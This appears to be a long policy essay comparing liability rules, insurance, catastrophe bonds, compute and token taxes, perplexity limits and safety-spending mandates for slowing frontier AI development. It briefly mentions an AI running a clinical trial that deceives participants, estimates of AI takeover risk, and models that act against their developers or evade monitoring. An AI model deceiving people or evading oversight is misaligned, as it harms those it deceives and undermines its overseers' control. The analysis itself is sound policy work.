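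Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of catastrophe after a near miss, while they still exist and have money. In one example, an AI system that runs a clinical trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The ordinary damages are $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from that risk was $2 billion, so each victim receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

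This works only if dangerous systems usually cause a small, provable harm first, as Weil acknowledges. If only one in ten does, developers expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Courts could multiply the award by ten, but that might bankrupt the company, and the original problem would return. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that punitive damages of this kind may be unconstitutional, that juries' estimates would vary wildly, and that companies might consider it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safety research. Weil replies that every policy against AI risk relies on such estimates, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This reply is fair, because setting a levy requires the same 0.2 percent estimate, made earlier and with less evidence.

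Because a company pays the levy before it releases a model, it can't escape the charge by going bankrupt. In the example of the $50 billion company, the regulator would collect the full $10 billion up front. A company that couldn't raise the money wouldn't release the model, which is the right outcome if the estimate is accurate.

The government could also make the developer deposit money and return it once the system has proved safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's. A catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally, so it cancels out when a company decides whether to lead or follow. A deposit that only the leader can lose does not cancel out. The leader deploys if the prize is worth more than

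(I + (1 − p)B) / (p(1 − 2s))

where I is the cost of deploying, p the probability that the system is safe, B the deposit and s the follower's share of the prize. If deploying costs $10 billion, the system is 90 percent likely to be safe and the follower gets a fifth, the leader needs a prize of at least $18.5 billion. A $100 billion deposit doubles that to $37 billion. The leader will therefore wait longer, even though the deposit could never compensate anyone for the end of the world.

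### Insurance and catastrophe bonds

Compulsory insurance makes a company pay every year towards a debt it might otherwise never pay. Weil would require more cover as models become more dangerous. A company that could find neither an insurer nor investors to put up the capital could not deploy its system. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) favors insurers over private safety auditors because insurers stake their own capital on the assessment, while an auditor that the developer chooses has a conflict of interest. Insurance needs liability behind it. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that without liability, companies probably won't bear the costs they create.

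Insurance has a mixed record of making industries safer. Trout collects cases in which insurers inspected their customers, enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, and others in which they underpriced risk to win business or helped customers hide information. Insured companies also have less reason to be careful. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risk, concludes that frontier developers need a single specialized insurer for catastrophes, ideally a mutual that they own together. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026), a plan by Trout and two colleagues, would have the mutual enforce standards and review incidents, with the members' own money at stake. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme that goes further and makes frontier companies share liability, giving each a reason to watch the others.

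The insurance market is too small to cover the harms in question. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, and that all US property and casualty insurers together have $1.1 trillion in capital. Existing policies almost certainly exclude acts of war and failures of critical infrastructure. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, says insurers are pulling back from even ordinary AI risks. Allen wants a healthy insurance market to speed up the use of AI. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, and its insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

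The government can cover the losses that insurers can't. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private cover, an industry pool for recurring losses and federal reinsurance for the worst events. Whether this scheme discourages risk depends on what the government charges for the reinsurance. Free reinsurance would subsidize the risk that a levy should discourage, while a premium equal to the expected cost would act as a risk levy. Trout notes that the US government calculated fees for its nuclear indemnity program by multiplying each plant's maximum power by a fixed amount, which rewarded operators only for building smaller plants. A tax on compute alone has the same defect, because it rewards developers only for using less compute.

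Catastrophe bonds bring in investors from outside the insurance industry. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes a version in which investors put money into a fund and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a defined disaster occurs, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose their money. How much each developer pays would depend partly on an independent index of its safety practices. Reti and Weil assume that investors expect to lose 2 percent of the fund a year. Investors would want that 2 percent back, plus another 8 to 12 percent for taking on a poorly understood risk, so the developer would pay 10 to 14 percent of the fund each year.

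Five developers paying $10 million a year each would support a fund of $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market might reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. At the start, each developer's annual payment would be about 1 percent of the cost of a $1 billion training run, so a safety discount would hardly influence anyone's plans. The bonds could still be a useful source of information, because investors would be betting money on the odds of a disaster. But a regulator could not simply set a levy equal to the bond price, which is five to seven times the expected loss. The price also carries no information about the worst cases, such as extinction, because nobody could collect on the bet.

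### How banks pay for their risk

American banks have paid for deposit insurance according to their risk since 1993. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors when a bank fails, using premiums it collects from banks in advance. Examiners rate every bank from 1 to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity (its ability to meet withdrawals) and exposure to market movements. For large banks, these ratings make up 30 percent of a performance score. The bank's ability to withstand losses on its assets counts for another 50 percent, and its ability to withstand a loss of funding for 20 percent. The FDIC then adjusts for how much the bank's failure would cost the insurance fund, and can move the total by up to 15 points on its own judgment. Since 2023, the resulting basic rate has been between 5 and 32 cents a year for every $100 of, roughly, the bank's liabilities.

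The riskiest large bank therefore pays about six times the rate of the safest, whereas two opinions about the same AI training run differed by a factor of 500. The FDIC could fit its formulas to thousands of failures since 1980. It also avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is charging each bank exactly the harm it is likely to cause. Instead, it sets a target size for its fund and uses the scores to divide the bill. Lawmakers could likewise choose the total AI levy on other grounds and use safety scores to divide it among developers. Assessors would then only have to rank developers, which is much easier than measuring their risk. But how much the levy slowed AI would depend on the total lawmakers chose.

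Even with all that data, the scores can miss a failure. Examiners had found liquidity problems at Silicon Valley Bank but still rated its liquidity satisfactory, and in March 2023 a run on deposits destroyed the bank within two days. The FDIC first estimated the cost to its fund at $20 billion. Legislators can also suspend the charge. From 1996 to 2006, more than 90 percent of banks paid no premium, because Congress had barred the agency from charging well-rated banks while the fund was above its target. An AI levy would look too high every year until the first catastrophe.

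The largest banks also face a capital surcharge, which is a requirement to fund more of their business with shareholders' money, not a fee they pay to anyone. Shareholders' money absorbs losses but usually costs more than debt. The Federal Reserve scores each bank on features such as its size, complexity, links to other institutions and reliance on short-term funding. The surcharge rises with the score in steps of half a percentage point and has reached 4.5 percent of risk-weighted assets at JPMorgan Chase.

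Banks have learned to lower their scores. Much of the score is based on year-end figures, so a bank just above a threshold can cut its derivatives and short-term lending in December and rebuild them in January. The Basel Committee, which writes the international standards, proposed in 2024 to use averages over the year instead. Large banks can also use their own models to estimate how risky their assets are. These estimates were often suspiciously low, and in 2017 the committee limited how far they could fall below the results of a standard formula. An AI developer could manipulate its assessment in similar ways, for example by leaving a stronger model unfinished until the assessment was over.

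### Whether anyone can score AI risk

The simplest way to score risk is to sort models into a few tiers. Evaluators test what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and its tier sets a multiplier on a basic charge, as in Christoph's permit scheme. Tiers are easy for evaluators to assign, but developers would aim to land just below each boundary, as banks do with regulatory thresholds. Tiers also don't determine how large the basic charge should be.

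Trout's 2024 plan would get an actual probability by surveying experts, including the developers. A developer would pay a fee for each training run above a size threshold. The fee would depend on the run's effective compute (its FLOP adjusted for the efficiency of the methods) and on the experts' estimates of the risk at that scale. To encourage honest answers, the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert answers the question and also predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn a bonus if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if the group predicted that 15 percent of experts would put the risk above one in ten thousand, and 30 percent do, those experts earn a bonus. In theory, honest answers earn the most as long as most others are honest. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its fee, because it would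 profit from a low one. The developer could still try to push up its rivals' fees.

The method can bring out what experts believe, but it can't supply knowledge they don't have. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes a practical way the US Treasury prices events with little history. Each year, the Treasury invents a detailed terrorist attack and asks insurers what they would lose. A similar exercise for AI would improve estimates of the damage. It wouldn't help estimate the probability, where disagreement is wider, because it assumes that the event happens.

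The AI Futures Project proposes capping the existential risk each company creates at 1 percent per month, using the average of several outside assessors' estimates. The figure comes from an example in which AI goes from automating all coding to beating top experts at almost everything in 18 months. In that example, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75 percent at full speed, and good regulation could reduce it to about 40 percent without letting China get ahead. Dividing 40 percent among three companies over 18 months gives roughly 1 percent per company per month. The group calls this rate enormously high and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Per hour, the AI ceiling is about 14,000 times as high.

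If a levy were based on the same scores and a catastrophe were valued at $100 trillion, a company exactly at the ceiling would owe $1 trillion a month, more than 80 times Anthropic's revenue for the whole second quarter of 2026. If the group's numbers are roughly right, charging for expected harm amounts to a ban, and a ceiling would do the same job more openly. If the true risk is a million times lower, the charge is $1 million a month, too little to affect a frontier developer's plans. A levy based on expected harm can adjust developers' plans without stopping development only if the risk lies somewhere in between, and assessors would have to measure the risk well enough to know whether it does.

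Assessors would also have to judge how much a company's safety work reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. In Gan's model, which uses the AI Futures Project's example, without safety research the final AI system is about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. The research has to halve the danger almost six times, which takes at least 17 months even if the company devotes all its compute to it. If the research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the company can't both stay under the ceiling and keep its delay within a year. An assessor who overestimated that productivity could approve a system far over the ceiling.

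The AI Futures Project has several doubts about its own proposal. Assessors would need a shared definition of takeover, which might mean anything from a chief executive losing the power to switch off a data center to the death of a billion people. METR, an independent evaluator, has published a risk report on frontier companies, but it contains no numerical estimates of risk. The scheme might also reward companies for keeping next month's risk low while they neglect research whose benefits come later.

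Averaging the assessors' estimates doesn't solve this. If nine assessors put a training run's added risk at one in a million and the tenth puts it at 1 percent, the average is about 0.1 percent and the levy is $100 billion. Using the median instead reduces the levy to $100 million. The choice of one assessor, or of one line in the rules, would affect the levy more than anything the developer did, so companies would focus on influencing those choices. A hostile government could also use them to punish a company it disliked. Nobody can prove that an assessor who estimated 0.5 percent should have estimated 2 percent. The group regards its compute rules as safer in this respect because cheating on them leaves evidence. For example, an auditor can check how many chips a company used for research.

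## Designs for a tax on training and research compute

A tax on compute requires a quantity that an auditor can count, but not an estimate of how likely a disaster is. Choosing the quantity is hard because developers will try to make the same progress with less of whatever is taxed, and some of the substitutes may be more dangerous than what they replace.

| Tax base | What the government counts | Who reports it |
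|---|---|---|
| A single training run | Operations that go into one model | The developer, with checks by the cloud company |
| All R&D compute | Operations in experiments, failed runs, data generation and final runs | The developer, from its records of computing jobs |
| Spending on compute | Dollars | The developer and the cloud company, from their accounts |
| Chips | AI chips, weighted by speed | The chipmaker at sale, or the data center owner every year |
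| Electricity | Kilowatt-hours | The utility |
| Training data | Bytes that a model trains on | The developer |
| Tokens sold | Tokens on customers' bills | The developer, with checks by the cloud company |

### Taxing training runs and data

The idea of taxing training runs came out of an exchange in 2023. Brian Slesinsky had suggested a small tax on each request a program sends to a language model, to discourage people from leaving models running by themselves in a loop. Mowshowitz replied in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* that a fixed charge per request would make people send fewer, longer requests, and would push developers to train the most powerful model they could so that each answer was worth the tax.

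Mowshowitz proposed taxing training runs instead, ideally at a rate that rises faster than the model's size, compute and data. Small models would stay cheap, and the government would have only a few large runs to monitor. Once a model was in use, officials could ask whether anyone had paid the tax on it, even if the developer had hidden the training run.

Suppose the tax in millions of dollars is the square of the compute used in a run, so that a developer owes $100 million for a run of 10 units and $400 million for a run of 20. The developer could train a model for 10 units, declare it finished, and then train it for another 10 as a new model, paying $200 million in total. To prevent this, the government has to calculate the tax on all the compute that has gone into the finished model and subtract the tax on the model the developer started from. The tax on the second stage is then $300 million,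 so the developer owes $400 million in total whether or not it splits the run.

A proposal for a data tax from the same year includes this correction. In its simplest form,

tax = Φ(final model) − Φ(starting model), where Φ = max(γPD − k, 0)

P is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the amount of training data in bytes. The rate γ depends on the type of data, and k exempts small models. With no exemption, a $1 billion tax on a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text implies a γ of about 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶ dollars. At that rate, the tax on a skin cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would be 73 cents.

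A tax on P times D, the number of parameters times the amount of training data, is close to a compute tax. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so P times D is roughly proportional to the operations in the run. But the formula misses some of them. A developer could train on the same data several times and pay the tax on it only once, or train the model on problems it generates itself.

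The data tax, unlike Mowshowitz's tax, rises in proportion to size. A good argument for this is that efficiency gains reduce a proportional tax less than a steeper one. Suppose a dangerous model would owe $1 trillion, and then somebody finds a way to build it with half as many parameters. A proportional tax falls to $500 billion, which is still prohibitive. A tax on the square of the size falls to $250 billion, and an exponential one might fall to $1 million. A very steep tax therefore has the same weakness as a fixed limit, because the government has to know where the danger starts.

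Any tax on single training runs also leaves developers other ways to get a better model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict text, were the path to better AI, just as developers were turning to reasoning at inference time. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and it uses most of the compute for this after the taxed run is over.

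Training a model to reason involves reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, reasoning training probably gives higher returns on extra compute than pretraining does. If so, an equal tax on every operation would push developers towards reasoning training, and a tax on pretraining alone would push them harder.

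Developers can also lower their tax through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. They owe little tax on the small model because the compute used to train the large model, which may belong to a rival, isn't counted. The government could tax them for that compute too, but only if it could find out where their training data came from.

The biggest gap in a tax on final training runs is that it exempts the experiments behind them, which felipecalerof thinks produce most new methods. The tax would still slow work on methods that need a large model. Reasoning, for example, would not have worked in a model the size of GPT-2, from 2019, however many experiments researchers had run.

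### Spending, chips and electricity

A tax on spending is easy to administer, because companies already keep accounts and cloud companies send bills. It works less well for a company like Google, which designs its own AI chips and decides what one division charges another. A startup could pay its cloud company partly in shares and report a low price for compute. felipecalerof would base the tax on the number of operations instead, because measures based on dollars or chip-hours are easier to game and affect companies unevenly.

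A charge per operation needs regular adjustment, though. If the cost of an operation halves, a fixed charge that used to add 20 percent to the cost adds 40 percent. But better methods reduce the number of operations needed for a given result, and so reduce the tax on it. The two effects might cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to.

Mowshowitz also suggested taxing the chips themselves, either once when they are new or continuously, which would give the government a record of where they are. A one-time tax makes a company buy chips more slowly and keep old ones longer. But it doesn't raise the cost of each experiment after the company has paid it, and it doesn't apply to chips already in data centers. An annual charge would cover the old chips too, but it would be the same whether the owner used them for research or left them idle.

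Electricity is the easiest quantity to measure, since every large data center has a meter, but it is a small part of the cost of computing. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and uses 1.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity per hour, including cooling, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The electricity costs 15 cents, so a tax that doubled its price would add only 7.5 percent to the cost of the chip-hour. Doubling the cost of the chip-hour would take a tax of $1.33 per kilowatt-hour, more than 13 times the price of the electricity. Long before the tax reached that level, companies would switch to more efficient chips or build generators on site, where the utility's meter would not record their output.

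Taxes on chips and electricity also share a fault that felipecalerof finds in moratoriums on new data centers. They fall as heavily on serving customers as on research, and they fall on specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and poses little risk. They suit a government that wants less computing in general, but a tax on R&D compute would work better for slowing frontier development.

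### A cap, a rising tax and a backstop

felipecalerof's design, from June 2026, combines the yearly cap on each company's R&D compute with the rising tax below it. The tax starts at a threshold that small developers don't reach, and a separate cap limits the compute in any single training run.

The cap on single runs is a backstop to the restrictions on R&D. Those restrictions slow progress mainly in the medium and long term, by reducing the number of new methods, and in the meantime a company could use its whole allowance to train one enormous model. A very large run is also harder to disguise as inference than thousands of small experiments are.

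felipecalerof doesn't propose any rates, so the numbers in this illustration are invented. A unit of compute costs $10 million. The first 100 units a year are free of tax, the next 300 carry a charge of $2 million each, the next 300 a charge of $5 million, and the last 300 a charge of $15 million. No company may use more than 1,000 units a year or put more than 200 into one run.

| R&D compute in a year | Cost before tax | Marginal rate | Total tax | Average rate |
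|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | $1 billion | 0% | $0 | 0% |
| 400 units | $4 billion | 20% | $0.6 billion | 15% |
| 700 units | $7 billion | 50% | $2.1 billion | 30% |
| 1,000 units | $10 billion | 150% | $6.6 billion | 66% |

The marginal rate is the tax on the last unit as a share of that unit's cost, and the average rate is the total tax as a share of the total cost. A company at the cap pays an average rate of 66 percent, but giving up its last unit would save it $25 million, of which $10 million is compute and $15 million is tax. A flat tax of 66 percent would take the same $6.6 billion from the company, but giving up the last unit would then save only $16.6 million. The rising rate gives the largest developers a stronger reason to cut back, while companies the size of MiniMax or Z.ai pay nothing.

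The tax also gives companies strong reasons to cheat. If the company at the cap split into two equal halves, each would owe $1.1 billion, saving $4.4 billion in total, and each could then grow to the full cap. The government would therefore have to add up the compute of related companies. Booking 300 units of research as inference would save $4.5 billion. As a check, felipecalerof suggests subtracting a company's reported inference from all the compute it owns, but this fails if the company lies about its inference. Some uses are also hard to classify, such as running a model to generate training data or to help the company's finance department.

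A tax on a developer's own research compute could miss other compute that contributes to its research. The AI Futures Project points out that a developer could pay an outside firm to generate training data, or train on records of how customers used its models, so that compute for serving customers doubles as research. The group would have companies agree to do neither. felipecalerof's rule covers payments to outside AI services if the results help the company's R&D. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose audited disclosures of how companies use their compute. They also count outside compute and mislabeled research among the evasions that worry them most.

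Even if everyone is honest, the tax weakens as AI improves. In the illustration, a developer that values each further unit at $14 million stops at 400 units, because the next one would cost $15 million. If better methods double that value to $28 million, the developer buys as many units as the cap allows. The government could raise the rates, but it would have to keep raising them as AI improves.

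felipecalerof sees some benefit in this weakening. While a slowdown holds developers back, chips and methods continue to improve, and the unused progress builds up into what people in the field call an overhang. If the government then lifts the restrictions all at once, developers can make larger and more efficient training runs than before and quickly recover much of the lost ground. A large overhang also makes the rules harder to enforce, because more companies and countries can afford to reach the forbidden level. A tax releases some of the pressure, since developers can pay to go further.

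For the same reason, felipecalerof opposes a six-month pause and prefers restrictions that last through the period when preparation is most useful, with rates and caps the government can change as evidence comes in. Because officials may react too slowly, the restrictions could tighten automatically when certain warning signs appear, or follow a preset schedule unless somebody overrides it. Starting early with a weak version might make a stronger one easier to accept later. It might also tempt a government to use the power when another policy would work better.

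Limits on each company also affect the leaders most, so followers can catch up. felipecalerof accepts that this makes some risks worse, and that companies learn from one another's published research however little compute each has. If this shared learning mattered a lot, the government would need a limit for the whole field, and the exemption for small developers would be harder to defend.

### Taxing tokens to protect workers

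Taxing tokens makes more sense if the aim is to replace the income tax that a government loses when AI takes over people's work. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, set as a percentage of what an AI company bills its customers for them. The tax would cover only final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. AI companies with revenue below a threshold would also be exempt.

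Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax to a tax on FLOP because the number of tokens more closely reflects how much work AI does. In their example, a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and its developer then finds a way to produce the same tokens with half the operations. The FLOP tax falls by half, although the code still replaces the same amount of a programmer's work, while the token tax stays the same. But the proposed tax is a percentage of the price, which limits this advantage, because the token tax also falls if competition forces the developer to pass its savings on to customers.

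The other advantages are more solid. The government can set a different rate for each family of models, and the customer's country collects the money no matter where the data center is.

Tokens are hard to count. The number of tokens in the same sentence varies between systems and languages, and reasoning models produce tokens that the customer never sees. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to check the reported counts from outside the model. If that fails, the government would charge an average rate for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would look inside it. They acknowledge that nobody has made the first two methods work yet, so for now auditors would need to look inside. A business that runs a freely available model on its own machines buys no tokens. felipecalerof expects more businesses to do this if the tax is high, which limits how far a government can raise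 it.

This kind of token tax does not fall on frontier research, because developers do not bill customers for experiments or for using their own models to write code. Irwin and colleagues rate the token tax as a low risk to innovation and the FLOP tax as a high one, and they exempt intermediate use to avoid discouraging investment in AI.

The tax would still affect research by reducing developers' revenue. Suppose a developer sells $20 billion of taxable tokens a year, and a 10 percent tax, passed on in full, makes customers buy 5 percent less. The developer loses $1 billion of revenue. It might cut research to compensate, or it might raise the money from investors, who value the company more for its next model than for this year's sales. The chips freed by the lower demand could be used for experiments, so research could speed up for a while.

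### Perplexity, and what a single measure misses

A government could try to measure how good a model is instead of counting what goes into it. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly discussed one such measure in late 2026. They were considering self-imposed limits for developers, but a tax based on the same measure would have the same problems.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not cross each one until they have become better at understanding and monitoring AI behavior (quoted by Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of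 1. Unlike a count of operations, perplexity reflects better methods as well as larger runs.

But perplexity captures little of what happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress came from reasoning and other later training. A tax on lower perplexity would have collected very little in those years. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that since February 2026 the logarithm of perplexity has fallen about seven times faster than before, by roughly 0.156 a year instead of 0.022. The same tax would suddenly have become heavy. OpenAI measured perplexity on a small sample of its own code, so the exact figures are uncertain.

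Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own curve and describing three drawbacks of perplexity as a limit. The most obvious is that it can stop the wrong model. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's example. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3 model but scores lower for overall capability (137 against 149), so a limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. GPT-4o predicts text about as well as o3 but scores only 127, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the capability gap between those two models to reinforcement learning.

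Developers could also deliberately worsen a model's perplexity without making the model much weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but there are probably subtler ones.

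Honest companies can get misleading scores too, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Two models might both give the correct next word a probability of one quarter. The model that treats the word as one token has a perplexity of 4, while the model that splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a perplexity of 2. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to correct.

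Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a tax on pretraining could slow the safer part of training and speed up the more dangerous part.

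Kaplan would therefore also track what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Several measures are harder to get around than one. They are also easier to use in a limit than in a tax, because a limit can stop any developer that crosses the threshold on one of them. A tax has to combine them into one bill, and developers would put their effort into whatever the formula weighted least.

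Larsen and colleagues still favor a perplexity limit as a first step. Their main reservation is that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them, and that rivals could steal these methods or a company could use them all at once if the limit ended. A tax on finished models has the same problem, whatever it measures. A tax on R&D compute at least makes the discoveries more expensive, though it does little about ideas that need hardly any compute to test.

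## Requirements and tax credits for safety spending

A government could also leave the price of compute alone and require developers to spend a set share of their resources on safety work, such as studying why models misbehave or monitoring them in use. This requirement slows capability research, the work that makes models more powerful, only if that research loses money, chips or staff. A developer can avoid that loss by raising its total budget.

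Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on R&D, 5 percent of it on safety, and a new law requires 25 percent. If its R&D budget stays the same, spending on capability research falls from $9.5 billion to $7.5 billion. But if investors put in another $2.7 billion, capability spending returns to $9.5 billion and safety spending rises to $3.2 billion. A company whose spending triples every year, as OpenAI's compute spending roughly has, reaches that larger budget in less than three months.

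Money is easier to replace than compute or staff. Data centers take a long time to build, so at first developers can get more chips only by outbidding other users. Researchers with experience of frontier models are even scarcer, and many of the people a safety team might hire now do capability work. Requiring a developer to devote a given percentage of its compute or staff to safety should therefore slow it more than requiring the same percentage of its money, at least until new chips arrive and new researchers gain experience.

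### How much developers spend on safety now

In the 2024 Science paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 24 co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use.

The best available figure from a frontier developer is far below a third. Safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If that week was typical, and R&D took about $6 billion of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of the year, safety work used about $360 million of compute in those six months, compared with $2 billion if it had taken a third.

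Compute probably understates the effort that goes into safety research. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, repeats Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs much less compute than frontier training. Ten people who study a small model for a year may use less compute than one large experiment. Bengio and colleagues wrote about budgets, which include salaries, but no frontier developer seems to have published what share of its spending goes to safety. Anthropic released the compute figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it also promises to let outside evaluators monitor such numbers.

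The share also depends on what counts as safety spending. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to its use of compute. If that applied to everything the company runs, monitoring would take a sixth of its total compute. A 15 percent mandate that counted monitoring would then require nothing new from OpenAI, while one that counted only research might require a lot.

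OpenAI's history shows how a commitment to spend a percentage on safety can weaken if the base is fixed. In July 2023 the company promised a new safety team 20 percent of the compute it had secured up to that date, spread over four years. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received it. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of total compute would have shrunk as the company grew. If compute tripled every year for three years, 20 percent of the original amount would be less than 1 percent of the new total.

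### Mallaby's tax and credit

The journalist Sebastian Mallaby proposed a "risk tax" in Foreign Affairs in 2026 that rewards safety spending without requiring it. A developer would owe 5 percent of what it spends on developing a model, minus a credit of 25 percent of what it spends on safety:

tax due = 0.05 × development cost − 0.25 × safety spending, but never less than zero

The developer of a $1 billion model owes $50 million in tax before the credit, and spending $200 million on safety work reduces that to zero. Each dollar of safety work costs the developer 75 cents up to that point and the full dollar after it.

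A company that cares only about money will pay the tax, because spending $200 million on safety to save $50 million in tax would leave it $150 million worse off than doing no safety work. The credit changes the decision only for projects that the company values at between 75 cents and a dollar for every dollar they cost.

Suppose the developer already spends $60 million on safety, or 6 percent of the model's cost. It gets a $15 million credit and owes $35 million. Hall and Van Reenen reviewed studies of ordinary research tax credits in *How effective are fiscal incentives for R&D?* (2000) and concluded that a dollar of credit produces about a dollar of extra research. At that rate, the developer raises its safety spending to $80 million and receives a $20 million credit. For its spending to reach $200 million, the price elasticity of safety research would have to be above 4, about four times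 what their review implies.

If existing safety spending counts toward the credit, the scheme may change nothing. A developer that already spends $220 million on safety owes no tax, gets no further tax reduction for spending more, and could cut $20 million of safety work and still owe nothing. How many companies are in this position depends on how development cost is defined. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, including about $500 million on final training runs. Assuming 6 percent of the total, or $300 million, went to safety, its credit would be $75 million. That would more than cover the $25 million tax if only final runs were taxed, but if all R&D compute were taxed, the tax would be $250 million and the company would still owe $175 million.

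A government could fix part of this by giving the credit only for spending above a baseline, as the US research credit does. But companies would then have a reason to keep their baseline low, and those that had spent the most on safety before the law would find it hardest to earn the credit.

None of these versions slows development much. A developer can owe at most 5 percent of its costs, and a company whose spending triples every year raises that spending by 5 percent in about two weeks. The credit is better suited to increasing safety research than to slowing development.

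### Minimum shares of compute

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed much stronger requirements that companies use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research. Either minimum could slow development by itself if it were high enough. The group combines them because companies need revenue and more safety research makes the extra time more useful. A company could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to nonprofits.

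The group chose a low starting share for safety, 5 percent, so that little would go wrong even if companies used all of it for capability research. Auditors inside the companies would check that workloads reported as customer service really are, and would adjust the rules until the published work seemed to improve safety without adding much to capabilities. The share would rise only after that.

A pilot of this kind would teach a government a lot but would barely slow companies down. Going from 5 to 25 percent would slow them more, and adding the 70 percent minimum for customers would have a still larger effect, because it would tie up nearly all the compute that a company could otherwise move into capability research.

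The group also sees a weakness in any constant percentage, because most of the extra time it provides comes early, while AI systems are relatively weak. The group would prefer that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems could help with safety research. A requirement that tightened as models improved would fit this aim better, if somebody could measure the improvement.

### Verified disclosures and the 15 percent cap

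A requirement set as a share of compute is of little use unless outsiders can check that share. Dean and Larsen designed their audited disclosures to support a cap that would limit companies' capability R&D to 15 percent of their compute from January 2027. They estimate that the cap would delay the most rapid phase of AI progress by about a year.

A company would start by logging every computing job in a database, with the type of chip and the number of chip-hours. For a research job, the record would list the person responsible, the code and the data, and link to any AI agent that started the job. For a customer's request, it would list the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the exchange was later used in training. For a monitoring job, it would link to what was being monitored. The company would then convert the chip-hours into a common unit, such as the equivalent hours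 on Nvidia's H100 chip.

Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs. A job counts as capability work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This includes training a stronger model, generating data for it, and running AI agents that help with the research. The company also estimates how much of its hardware sits idle.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with invented but plausible shares:

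| Use of compute | Without a slowdown | With a moderate slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capability R&D, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checks for misuse by customers | 4% | 11% |
| R&D with hardly any effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

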